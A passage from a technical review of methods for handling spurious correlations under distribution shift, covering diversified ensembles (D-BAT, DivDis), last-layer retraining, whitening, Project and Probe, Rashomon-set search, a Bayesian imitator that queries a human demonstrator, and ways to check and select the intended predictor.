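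This restriction helps prevent the problem in the earlier blue-tint example, where a D-BAT predictor could classify by the ground and reverse its answer whenever the tint was present. A linear head can't do this if the ground and the tint are separate features. It would have to answer "cow" for untinted grass and tinted sand but "camel" for tinted grass and untinted sand, and no weighted sum of the two features separates those pairs. The protection is only partial, because one of the backbone's 1,024 features may already combine ground and tint.

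### Whether the backbone keeps the intended feature

Pagliardini and colleagues criticize Teney and colleagues' method for relying on a fixed, pretrained encoder (or backbone). They argue that if simplicity bias has made the encoder discard a feature, that feature is "effectively lost" to every predictor that uses the encoder. In D-BAT, each network can learn its own features.

However, networks often learn features that their predictions don't reflect. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% on images of the birds against plain gray. A network trained only on birds against gray reached 95.5%.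 The first network had therefore learned almost as much about the birds, but the background influenced its predictions more than the birds did.

*Deep Feature Reweighting* replaces the network's last layer with a new one trained on a small labeled set in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. On the ordinary version of Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%.

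Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks that had not been pretrained, using stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten digit above a harder picture. When the digit and the class of the lower picture were perfectly correlated, the networks again followed the digit, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the networks' final features to identify the class of the lower picture. This worked well when the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or a truck. When the correlation was 99%, it worked for cars and trucks too.

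The objection from Pagliardini and colleagues is therefore correct for a backbone trained only on source data with a complete correlation, if the intended feature is much harder to learn than the spurious one. A backbone pretrained on other data wasn't trained on data with that correlation. It might still lack the intended feature, but only because its pretraining didn't require it. ImageNet's labels distinguish many kinds of bird, so Waterbirds is a favorable test. Medical images are less like ImageNet, and Le, Schlötterer and Seifert found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) that networks with a retrained last layer remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

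Later studies clarified why retraining the last layer works. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with Group DRO. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with Group DRO. Retraining both models' last layers on balanced data changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%, so Group DRO's advantage had come mostly from how its last layer weighted the features. Architecture and pretraining affected feature quality far more than the training method did.

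The retraining data matter as much as the features. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated reports that last-layer retraining helps even when the held-out data used for it come from the same unbalanced source as the training data. They found no improvement when the held-out set had exactly the same group proportions as the training set. The earlier gains came mainly from steps that made the groups more balanced, such as equalizing the classes. If the intended and spurious features are completely correlated, the data contain no examples where the two disagree, so there is nothing to rebalance. Last-layer retraining can then show that a backbone contains the intended feature only if someone labels such examples from another source.

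A feature that is hard to recover from the last layer may be easier to recover from an earlier one. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained linear classifiers on different layers of frozen networks, using labeled data from the changed conditions. For ResNets, the best earlier layer beat the last one by 1.6 to 16.8 percentage points on four datasets. For vision transformers, the difference ranged from −0.2 to 1.3 points on three datasets. Designers who freeze a ResNet could therefore attach heads to several layers. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) similarly notes that when features seem to be missing after an intervention on a trained network, a different final classifier might still recover them.

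### Why a linear head may still choose the shortcut

Even if a backbone's features encode both the animal and the ground, a linear head trained on them in the usual way may rely more on the ground. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, attribute this to the scale of the features. When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent tends toward the classifier with the smallest squared weights that still gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Suppose the animal feature is +1 or −1 and the ground feature is +5 or −5. A classifier that uses only the animal needs a weight of 1, while one that uses only the ground needs a weight of 0.2. The squared weight is therefore 25 times as large for the animal (1) as for the ground (0.04).

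More generally, the cost that training minimizes is

Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

where λₖ is the variance of the data along direction k, and vₖ is how strongly the classifier uses that direction after rescaling it to a variance of 1. Directions with a large variance are cheap. *Whitening* removes this advantage by rescaling the features and removing the correlations between them before training, so that every direction has the same variance. It requires no labels and no knowledge of the spurious feature.

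Holstege and colleagues analyzed synthetic data in which the spurious feature matched the label in 90% of training examples and was five times as large as the intended one. At the noise level in their experiment, their formula gives the intended feature a contribution of about 0.97 to the whitened classifier and the spurious feature about 0.02. But the theorem behind this formula excludes complete correlations. If the correlation were complete and both features were equally noisy, they would be indistinguishable after whitening and would contribute equally. A cow on sand would then get a score near zero, the same compromise as the diagonal boundary in the two-coordinate toy task. The designers would therefore still need a disagreement loss or some target labels.

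*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports that a linear layer can predict both the label and the spurious feature well from pretrained features, but that removing the spurious feature directly isn't straightforward, even with full knowledge of it.

### Project and Probe

Chen and colleagues use source labels to reduce the frozen features to a few useful directions, then use a few target labels to combine them. Their main experiments used CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, as the backbone. The procedure has four steps:

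1. Run all the source and target images through the frozen backbone and store their features.
2. Find the direction in feature space whose score best predicts the source labels.
3. Find the best direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, and repeat until there are d directions.
4. Convert each labeled target image into its d scores, and train a linear classifier (the *probe*) on them.

If f(x) stands for the features of image x and L_S for the source loss, direction i is

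Πᵢ = argmin L_S(Πᵢ · f(x), y), subject to Πᵢ ⊥ Πⱼ for every j < i

Their published code trains all the directions together for 100 steps and makes them perpendicular again after each step. Unlike DivDis, the method needs no unlabeled target data to make the directions differ, and it combines them instead of selecting one.

Blending helps when no single direction follows the intended rule. In the earlier two-number description of the photographs, a cow on grass is (1, 1) and a cow on sand is (1, −1). If the animal and the ground are equally easy to use, the first direction is (1, 1)/√2, which gives a cow on sand a score of zero. The only perpendicular direction, apart from its sign, is (1, −1)/√2, which gives every source photograph a score of zero. Neither direction follows the animal rule, but their sum does, because it is proportional to (1, 0). A probe can learn this combination from a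 few target photographs that include mismatched ones. As the second direction shows, perpendicular directions need not all predict the source labels, because the constraint applies only to the weights.

The choice of d involves a tradeoff. Apart from constants and a term that doesn't depend on d, Chen and colleagues bound the extra target error by

(part of the best target classifier outside the d directions) + √(d/M)

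where M is the number of labeled target images. With 16 labels, using four directions instead of all 1,024 makes the second term 16 times smaller. The first term may be large, however, if the target data require a feature that the source data ranked low. In the Waterbirds experiments, one direction was enough for target images whose backgrounds still matched the birds. Mismatched birds required more directions and more labels.

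Chen and colleagues report improvements of 5–15% over earlier methods when target labels are scarce. On four datasets, including Waterbirds and the four-block images with a complete correlation, their method was best or tied for best with any number of labels from 2 to 128 per class. The table shows accuracy on two more datasets, Living17 (17 kinds of animal) and FMoW (62 types of building and land use in satellite images).

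| Labeled target images per class | Living17, 1 | Living17, 5 | FMoW, 1 | FMoW, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random directions** | 85.7% | 99.2% | 16.3% | 33.3% |
| **Linear classifier on all features** | 87.1% | 98.8% | 17.5% | 35.1% |
| **Project and Probe** | 91.2% | 99.2% | 20.2% | 37.2% |

The advantage was largest with one or two labels per class and had almost disappeared on Living17 with five. These counts exclude the separate set of labeled target data that Chen and colleagues used to choose d, the learning rate and the stopping point. They describe tuning without such a set as an open problem. A designer with only one label per class would have to guess how many directions to keep.

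### Sensitivity to architecture and pretraining

Benoit and colleagues tested DivDis and D-BAT with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. They used Office-Home, with photographs as the test set, and a version of Waterbirds in which bird type and background are completely correlated in the training data. The table shows six of the combinations, with average accuracy for Office-Home and worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds. The D-BAT results are for its second predictor, and the DivDis results are for the better of its two heads. MAE, DINO and MoCo-v2 are ways to pretrain on ImageNet without labels.

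| Network and pretraining | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ViT-B/16, with labels** | 79.2% | 70.7% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| **ResNet-50, with labels** | 58.2% | 55.9% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| **ViT-B/16, MAE** | 61.9% | 47.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| **ViT-B/16, DINO** | 61.6% | 10.3% | 47.6% | 11.2% |
| **ResNet-50, MoCo-v2** | 27.1% | 28.3% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
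| **ResNet-50, none** | 9.5% | 7.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

The best model beat the second-best by 10 to 21 points, depending on the dataset and method. ViT-B/16 pretrained with labels was best on Office-Home, and ResNet-50 pretrained with labels was best on Waterbirds. Adding more predictors to the second-best model did not close the gap. ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to performance on these datasets. The MAE model had the highest ImageNet accuracy of the ten models but finished 12 to 32 points behind the best one.

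Some of this sensitivity is present without diversification. On Office-Home, the two models that did best with D-BAT reached 75.9% and 61.2% with ordinary training, and this difference accounts for most of the gap between their D-BAT results. On Waterbirds, by contrast, MoCo-v2 had the highest worst-group accuracy after ordinary training, at 35.6%, but D-BAT raised it by only half a point. For the ResNet-50 pretrained with labels, D-BAT raised it from 30.1% to 67.7%. Choosing a model by its worst-group accuracy before diversification would therefore have selected MoCo-v2, which did much worse than this ResNet-50 after D-BAT.

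Some of the failures may also be due to the training settings. The DINO model reached 55.5% on Office-Home with ordinary training, so it had useful features, but it reached only 10.3% with DivDis. Benoit and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model, and a different one might have worked better for DivDis with DINO.

These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who tried five backbones and found that Project and Probe worked better with backbones that were better on ImageNet. The difference may arise because Project and Probe uses target labels to weight the features, so it can benefit from any useful feature the backbone provides. DivDis and D-BAT have to isolate the intended feature before any target labels are available, and better features don't guarantee that they will isolate it.

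Pretraining may determine which rule a predictor learns even when it has little effect on how learnable that rule is. Benoit and colleagues measured learnability with an *agreement score*, which is how often two new networks, trained from different starting points on a rule's labels, agree on new images. On Waterbirds, the intended rule scored 0.84 and randomly chosen labels scored 0.55. The rules that DivDis found scored 0.91 without pretraining and 0.86 with it, so neither was arbitrary, but pretraining raised worst-group accuracy from 28.9% to 81.3%. With D-BAT, the agreement score was 0.89 without pretraining and 0.86 with it, while worst-group accuracy rose from 25.3% to 59.1%. Without pretraining, both methods found a rule that networks learn easily but that was not the intended rule of recognizing birds.

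### How unlabeled data can reverse the ranking

The best network can also depend on the unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues demonstrated this by training a ResNet18 and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network with no built-in structure for images, with D-BAT. The intended rule divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into two groups of five. The researchers also constructed two spurious rules, one especially easy for an MLP to learn and one especially easy for a ResNet18. All three rules gave the same label to each of about 12,000 training images, so each network's first predictor should have learned the spurious rule that was easy for it.

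They then prepared two unlabeled sets of about 24,000 images each. In one, the MLP's easy rule was wrong on every image and the ResNet18's was wrong on half. In the other, the MLP's was wrong on half and the ResNet18's was wrong on every image. The table gives accuracy on new images like those in the unlabeled set.

| Unlabeled images | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| **MLP's easy rule always wrong, ResNet18's wrong half the time** | 89.2% | 56.7% |
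| **ResNet18's easy rule always wrong, MLP's wrong half the time** | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The training images and their labels were the same throughout. D-BAT works best at a mix rate of 100%, which explains the results. If the first predictor is wrong on only half of the unlabeled images, a second predictor that always disagrees with it is wrong on the other half.

The effect was less symmetrical when a vision transformer replaced the MLP. The transformer scored 76.4% on its favorable set and 68.1% on the other, while ResNet18 scored 79.0% and 58.1%. Benoit and colleagues built these datasets to produce a reversal, so the experiment shows that a reversal can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary data. They did not run the experiment with DivDis.

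The mix rate that matters for D-BAT therefore depends on both the data and the rule the first predictor learned. Designers who change the network should measure the mix rate again, even if they keep the same unlabeled images. They can label a random sample of target inputs and count the first predictor's mistakes. If the predictor gets 10 out of 20 wrong, the mix rate between its rule and the intended one is probably near 50%, a rate that suits the DivDis loss better than D-BAT's.

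## Checking whether the intended rule is in the ensemble

Suppose training produces one head that classifies cows and camels by the ground and another that classifies them by the light. The heads disagree on some target photographs, as the objective requires, but neither classifies by the animal itself. A selection procedure can only choose between these two heads, whatever labels the designers provide. The designers therefore need some evidence that the ensemble contains the intended rule before they choose.

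### Why disagreement does not guarantee coverage

With q classes and n target inputs, there are qⁿ possible lists of answers, so two classes and 20 target photographs give 1,048,576 lists. Benoit and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible network could produce any of these lists and still fit the source labels. Even if every predictor labels the 15 ordinary photographs correctly, there are 32 ways to label the five mismatched ones, and only one matches the animal rule on all five.

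Requiring the predictors to disagree rules out many ensembles, but it can still allow ones with no accurate predictor. In their Proposition 2, Benoit and colleagues consider n target inputs, each with two possible labels. They prove that there can be 2n − 1 predictors such that any two agree on at most half of the inputs, yet none labels more than half correctly.

For example, suppose there are four inputs and two labels, + and −, and the correct label is + for all four inputs.

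| Answers on the four inputs | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| **+ + + + (intended rule)** | 4 |
| **+ − + −** | 2 |
| **+ + − −** | 2 |
| **+ − − +** | 2 |
| **− − − −** | 0 |
| **− + − +** | 2 |
| **− − + +** | 2 |
| **− + + −** | 2 |

Any two rows agree on two inputs, or on none if they are exact opposites. For example, the second and third rows agree on the first and last inputs. The seven predictors below the intended rule therefore meet the diversity condition, yet none of them beats chance. An eighth predictor could meet it only by following the intended rule, because every other list of answers agrees with at least one of the seven on three or more inputs.

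The general proof uses the Hadamard code from coding theory, a set of 2n lists of length n in which any two lists differ in at least half of their positions. Any list in the code can be turned into the intended rule by finding the positions where it differs from the correct answers and reversing every list's answers at those positions. This doesn't change the number of positions where any two lists differ. Removing the intended rule then leaves 2n − 1 diverse predictors that do no better than chance.

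The proposition's wording covers any number of inputs, but the proof works only for numbers that have such a code, such as the powers of two. With three inputs, at most four lists can differ this much from one another, not six. This hardly weakens the result, since an ensemble for 1,024 target photographs could still have 2,047 diverse predictors and lack a useful one. Benoit and colleagues prove a similar result for some larger numbers of classes. With three classes and nine inputs, an ensemble can have 26 predictors, any two of which agree on at most a third of the inputs, and none of which gets more than a third right.

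The proposition shows that such ensembles exist, but not that training would produce them. It is also consistent with D-BAT's guarantee for a mix rate of 100%. At that rate, the first predictor is wrong on every target input, like the row with four minus signs, and only the intended rule disagrees with it everywhere. But when the first predictor is right on some target inputs and wrong on others, the designers can't tell from a measure of disagreement whether they have found the intended rule.

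### Coverage in small problems

Lee and colleagues tested coverage on their two-coordinate toy task. A straight boundary that fits the source data in this task must pass through the center, so only its angle can vary, over a range of 90 degrees. They trained 20 linear heads with DivDis, and the boundaries spread over the whole range, including the diagonal that ordinary training finds. Twenty evenly spaced boundaries would be less than five degrees apart, so any linear rule the designers might want would be close to one of them.

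This worked because a single angle describes every candidate. Describing a flat boundary through the center of a ten-coordinate space takes nine angles, and trying 20 settings for each would give about 500 billion combinations. An ensemble for photographs can't cover the possibilities this way, so training has to find the few rules that matter.

The four-block images, or collages, are a harder test with four known features. Each combines a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, a piece of clothing and a small photograph from CIFAR-10. In the source data, any one block is enough to predict the label, while in the unlabeled data the four blocks vary independently. Lee and colleagues tested each feature separately, using images labeled according to that block alone, and recorded the accuracy of the best predictor in the ensemble. They compared DivDis with the gradient penalty of Teney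 and colleagues.

| Best accuracy on each feature | Digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR-10 photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Upper bound** | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| **DivDis, 2 heads** | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| **DivDis, 4 heads** | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| **Gradient penalty, 8 separate models** | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| **Gradient penalty, 16 separate models** | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
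| **Gradient penalty, 32 models with shared weights** | 99.6% | 50.7% | 50.1% | 50.2% |

Chance is 50%. With two heads, one head must have relied almost entirely on the digit. A head that follows the digit 98% of the time can't be far above chance on an independent feature, so the other head presumably used a mixture of the house number and the clothing. Using four heads instead of two improved every score, but only the digit came close to its upper bound. The best head for each feature achieved 63% of the possible improvement over chance for the house number, 59% for the clothing and 18% for the photograph. If the photograph were the intended feature, none of the four heads would predict it well.

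The conditions also favored DivDis. Any two of the four rules disagree on half of the unlabeled images, which is the best mix rate for DivDis's objective. The researchers also knew there were four features to find. They stress that using the right number of heads is important, but designers usually don't know how many rules fit their data.

Lee and colleagues report that the gradient penalty overtakes DivDis on these images when it has up to 96 separate models, but this advantage depends on the images being small. When they doubled the images' width and height, 16 models with the penalty learned only the digit, with accuracies between 49.6% and 52.0% on the other three features. Four DivDis heads still reached 73.0% on the house number and 69.2% on the clothing, though only 52.7% on the photograph.

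### Larger ensembles on realistic images

Benoit and colleagues trained up to five predictors to try to improve results on Office-Home and on Waterbirds with a complete correlation. For each method and dataset, they used the network that ranked second in their comparison of architectures and pretraining. The table gives the best predictor's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and average accuracy on Office-Home.

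| Number of predictors | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds, D-BAT** | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| **Waterbirds, DivDis** | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| **Office-Home, D-BAT** | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| **Office-Home, DivDis** | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

D-BAT keeps its earlier predictors, so adding more can't make its best result worse. On Waterbirds, the third, fourth and fifth predictors scored only about 45% each. DivDis trains all of its heads together, and on Office-Home its best head became slightly worse each time a head was added. The changes for DivDis on Waterbirds are too small to interpret, since its results with two heads varied by about ten points between runs.

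The D-BAT objective may partly explain the weak third predictor on Waterbirds. With two classes, if the first two predictors confidently give opposite answers on an input, the third has to agree with one of them. D-BAT minimizes the average of the two agreement terms, which is lowest when the third predictor gives each label a probability of 50%, so training pushes it toward 50% on the inputs that separate the first two rules. With the 65 classes of Office-Home, the third predictor can disagree with both, and its accuracy there was about the same as the second predictor's.

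Benoit and colleagues also trained DivDis with up to 64 heads on Waterbirds, using a ResNet-50 pretrained with labels. The accuracy of the best head fell as the number of heads grew. They suspect that the objective stops controlling the heads well once there are more than about eight, because it averages the mutual information over all pairs. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so two identical heads with balanced answers add only about 0.0003 to the average, compared with 0.69 when they are the only pair. They suggest penalizing the most similar pair instead, so that averaging would not dilute the penalty for a few duplicates. Their result is therefore evidence against simply adding heads to DivDis, not against large ensembles in general. They did not test D-BAT at this size because it would have taken too much compute.

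More heads helped on the collages because the collages had four strong features, and two heads couldn't follow all of them. On Waterbirds and Office-Home, the extra predictors apparently learned rules no closer to the intended one.

### Why the worst case is uncommon

Two predictors are often enough in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, although under Proposition 2 even thousands can fail. The difference comes from the network's inductive bias. Most of the 2ⁿ lists of answers follow no pattern, and a network trained on source labels is unlikely to produce them.

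Benoit and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with the agreement score they also used on Waterbirds, where a higher score means that networks learn a rule more easily. The intended rule again split the ten classes into two groups, and a second, easily learned rule gave the same labels on all the training images. The intended rule scored 0.83, and random labels on the unseen images scored 0.63. D-BAT and DivDis found rules that scored 0.82 and 0.81, so networks learn them about as easily as the intended rule. But the predictors' test accuracies were only 60.1% and 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Two other architectures gave similar results.

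The networks had learned regular patterns, but most were the wrong ones. Benoit and colleagues built this experiment on earlier work by Atanov and colleagues, which had found many ways to divide CIFAR-10 that networks learn easily but that don't match human categories. Preferring learnable rules therefore makes the search much smaller but doesn't ensure that it includes the human concept.

ACE relies on the stronger assumption that human concepts divide data at natural gaps. Daniels and colleagues base this on the *natural abstractions hypothesis*, the idea that different learning systems tend to learn the same concepts, including those that people use. The hypothesis would have to hold for the particular backbone used. They consider the fact that heads can still disagree over unrelated features a fundamental limitation of ACE.

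### Searching among equally accurate models

Another approach to coverage is to list the *Rashomon set*, the set of models whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best model's. This set is close to the near-optimal set. A program can list all of it for decision trees, which classify by a sequence of simple questions. *REALITrees* (2026) uses such a list as the committee for query by committee, so that its members represent every accurate tree and not just those that random resampling produces.

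Computing the exact Rashomon set is generally intractable for neural networks, so *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses an *empirical* Rashomon set, which contains only the models that particular training procedures produce. If every procedure favors models that classify by the ground, the set can be large and still contain no model that classifies by the animal.

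Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026), in *DIVERSE*, proposed a way to explore part of the set without retraining. They start from one trained network and insert layers that scale and shift its internal signals. Where the original network has a signal h, the modified one has

γ(z) × h + β(z)

The numbers in z are the only ones that change during the search. Fixed random matrices convert z into a scale γ between 0 and 2 and a shift β between −1 and 1 for each signal. At z = 0, the scale is 1 and the shift is 0, which gives the original network. An evolutionary algorithm tries many values of z, keeps the higher-scoring ones as a guide, and samples new values near them. The score is

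disagreement with the original network × exp(−Δ² / 2ε²)

where Δ is the relative increase in training loss and ε is the tolerance. If ε is 5%, a model whose loss is 5% higher keeps 61% of its disagreement score, while one whose loss is 10% higher keeps only 14%. After the search, Eerlings and colleagues discard any model that falls outside the tolerance on validation data.

On handwritten digits, chest X-rays and CIFAR-10, Eerlings and colleagues used DIVERSE to find sets of models about as diverse as those from retraining, with less computation. But DIVERSE measures disagreement on the training inputs. When the correlation is complete, the animal rule and the ground rule agree on all of those inputs, so switching between them does not raise the score. Designers could measure disagreement on target photographs instead, which would make the score more like D-BAT's. The search would still stay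 close to one trained network, so it could find the animal rule only if rescaling that network's existing signals could produce it.

### A Bayesian alternative

Designers can also avoid relying on a small ensemble by keeping every sufficiently probable rule and asking for help when the rules differ. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, developed this idea for a program, the *imitator*, that learns to choose actions as a human demonstrator would. It has a list of candidate *policies*, or rules for choosing actions, and each policy has a prior weight. Every action by the demonstrator shifts weight toward the policies that gave it a high probability. At each step, the imitator proceeds as follows:

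1. Rank the policies by their current weight.
2. Keep a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it.
3. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives it.
4. Take each action with that lowest probability, and use the probability left over to ask the demonstrator to act.

In the cow and camel example, the actions are the two labels, and the demonstrator is a person who labels photographs. Suppose the imitator has kept an animal policy and a ground policy. For a cow on sand, the animal policy gives "cow" a probability of 90% and the ground policy gives it 20%. The lowest probabilities are 20% for "cow" and 10% for "camel", which add up to 30%, so the imitator asks the person the other 70% of the time. For a cow on grass, both policies give "cow" 90%, so the imitator never asks.

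The prior can give more weight to the wrong rule without excluding the right one. For example, the ground policy might start with 1,000 times the weight of the animal policy. Both policies predict the source labels equally well, so those labels don't change the ratio. With α = 0.01, the imitator would drop the animal policy and follow the ground policy without asking. With α = 0.0001, it would keep both.

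Cohen and colleagues prove that the demonstrator's true policy always remains among the kept ones with a probability of at least

1 − α / w

where w is the true policy's prior weight. If w is one in 1,000 and α is one in 100,000, the probability is at least 99%. As long as the true policy remains, the imitator's own choices converge to the demonstrator's. Events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge also remain unlikely with the imitator, provided that the effects of an action don't depend on which of them chose it. DivDis and D-BAT have no comparable guarantee for data with an unknown mix rate.

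The price is the number of questions. The chance of asking eventually approaches zero, and Cohen and colleagues limit the expected sum of its cubes over all steps to

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

With two actions and the values above, this limit is about 5 × 10¹⁹, far too large to be useful. The imitator did much better in a simulation of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. With about half a million candidate policies, it queried the travel agent an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps over 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three eighths of the steps, so the imitator referred roughly 4% of their requests to the agent, and no client left.

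But the list in this simulation included the true policy. The guarantee requires this, and also requires α to be well below a prior weight that nobody knows. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that in many realistic cases the list can't include the true policy. They suggest a good approximation might be enough, but do not prove it. A list of all sufficiently fast programs would be broad enough for many purposes, but no real computer could come close to comparing them all. Learning can also be slow if many policies are almost right. If one differs from the true policy only at the first step, another only at the second, and so on, the demonstrator has to rule them out one at a time.

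Cohen and colleagues also cite experiments by Menda and others in which an imitator defers to the demonstrator when the members of an ensemble disagree enough. This method is practical with neural networks, and it made the imitator more robust in those experiments. However, it uses a few trained networks in place of the list of policies, so the intended policy may again be missing.

A commenter on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (abramdemski, 2021), a post on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, raised a different objection. The commenter argued that this kind of imitator prevents dangerous behavior by suppressing creativity, since it takes only actions that the demonstrator might take. Anyone who wants a system to find new solutions would still have to resolve the ambiguity in its goal. This objection matters little for sorting photographs, where the designers want exactly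 the labels a person would give, but more for an agent that should find better solutions than its demonstrator.

### Signs that a predictor is missing

Designers can repeat the collage experiment on a small scale by planting a feature in their own data. For example, they could add a faint dot to every source photograph of a cow and to none of the camels, then add the dot to target photographs at random. The dot is then another feature that completely predicts the source labels. Since the designers know which photographs have dots, they can check whether any head follows the dot without having to label any target photographs. They should also train a separate network on data where only the dot predicts the label, to confirm that the network can learn it. If it can, but no head follows the dot, the ensemble lacks at least one learnable rule and may lack others.

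Passing this test is weaker evidence. In the collages, every ensemble in the table learned the digit, but none came close to the upper bound for the photograph. Planting a series of features, from easy to difficult, would show roughly how difficult a feature can be before the ensemble misses it. The test also changes the problem, because a head may learn an easy dot instead of the feature it would otherwise have learned. If the dots are placed at random, the dot rule disagrees with every other rule on about half of the target photographs, which suits DivDis. Designers who expect a mix rate of 10% should label a small set of target photographs so that they can make the dots conflict with the animal about 10% of the time.

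An ensemble can also contain the intended rule while failing to recover another known feature. Daniels and colleagues trained two-head ensembles on the ordinary version of Waterbirds and compared the heads' predictions with the true labels for both bird and background. DivDis averaged 91.0% accuracy for the bird but only 72.9% for the background, while ACE with a bound of 50% averaged 92.8% and 90.7%. DivDis thus did almost as well as ACE on the intended rule, the bird, but largely missed the background.

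Designers can check more directly with the labels they collect for selection. A selection procedure always returns a best head, so they should look at that head's accuracy, not just its rank. If the best head gets only 10 of 16 labeled photographs right, it almost certainly doesn't follow a rule that is 95% accurate on such photographs, because that rule would do so badly less than once in 10,000 attempts. Some of the labels should come from photographs on which all the heads agree, because a search for disagreement can't reveal a mistake they share. A random sample of 300 unanimous answers without an error would suggest that the heads share a mistake on less than about 1% of such inputs.

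Training a second ensemble with a different architecture can reveal gaps in the first without any target labels. If one of the new heads fits the source labels but matches none of the earlier heads on the target photographs, the first ensemble was incomplete. Benoit and colleagues suggest also varying the architecture and pretraining of the predictors within a single ensemble. Repeated runs that find nothing new are some evidence of good coverage, but all the networks may be missing the same rule.

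Some models first predict named concepts, such as beak shape or wing color, and then use them to choose a label. For these models, *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures *concept coverage* by listing each model's ten most important concepts and counting the distinct concepts across all the lists. Designers who know the intended rule depends on beak shape can check whether beak shape appears on any model's list. A high count doesn't mean any one model combines the concepts correctly, and the measure can't detect a concept that nobody named.

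## Selecting the intended predictor

If the ensemble contains a head that follows the intended rule, the designers need information beyond the source labels to identify it. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to get it. A person can inspect which parts of the source images each head uses, which requires no target labels. The designers can label a random sample of target inputs, even before training begins. Or they can wait until the heads are trained and label the inputs on which they disagree most, which usually takes far fewer labels than a random sample. The selection method doesn't change the heads themselves, so it affects only the effort and the risk of picking the wrong one.

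### Inspecting the predictors on source data

Two heads can give the same answer for different reasons. Grad-CAM draws a heat map over an image to show which regions contributed most to a network's answer. For a photograph of a cow on grass, the animal head's map should be brightest over the cow and the ground head's over the grass. A person who knows the task can then choose the animal head.

Lee and colleagues tried this on the stacked images that pair a handwritten digit with a car or truck. On a randomly chosen source image, both heads predicted the same label, but one heat map covered the digit and the other covered the vehicle. The heat maps for six more images were just as clear. If a dataset includes outlines of the objects, a program could compare the heat maps with those outlines.

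These images suit the method unusually well because the two features occupy separate halves of the picture and the researchers knew which half mattered. A heat map can't distinguish a head that uses the cow's shape from one that uses its color, and it helps little when a head relies on evening light, which covers the whole photograph.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on planted spurious signals and tested three kinds of explanation: scores for input features, measures of reliance on concepts, and rankings of training examples. All three were ineffective when the user didn't know the signal in advance, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature scores could also indicate a spurious signal in models that didn't use one, which might lead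 designers to reject the right head. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more favorable assessment of some explanation methods and proposes a common way to compare them when the signal is unknown.

Designers can check a heat map by editing the photograph. If the map highlights the cow but the head changes its answer when the designers replace the grass with sand, the map is misleading. The edited photograph is also a disputed input whose label the designers know, so it may be more useful than the map for selecting a head.

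### Labeling random target inputs

The designers can label a random sample of inputs and choose the head that gets the most of them right. They can reuse these labels for other ensembles, and can also use them to estimate how accurate the chosen head will be in deployment.

To work out how many labels they need, suppose the best head is more accurate than every other head by at least g. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of m independent results between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expected value. For one head,

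P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²)

If every measured accuracy is within g/2 of the true one, no other head can overtake the best. Setting t = g/2 limits the chance of a larger error to 2 exp(−mg²/2) for each head. With N heads, the chance that at least one has such an error is at most N times this. Setting that total equal to an acceptable failure probability d and solving for m gives

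m = (2/g²) ln(2N/d)

For d = 0.05 and g = 0.4, this is about 55 labels for two heads and 104 for a hundred. The number of heads has little effect because it is inside the logarithm. The gap has a much larger effect, and halving it to 0.2 raises the figure for two heads to 220.

Lee and colleagues derive the same bound in an appendix, writing the gap as the difference in risk between the best head and the second best. If risk means error rate, the two gaps are identical. Their proof assumes that the labeled examples are drawn independently at random from the target data, so it doesn't cover DivDis's usual procedure of labeling the inputs the heads disagree on most.

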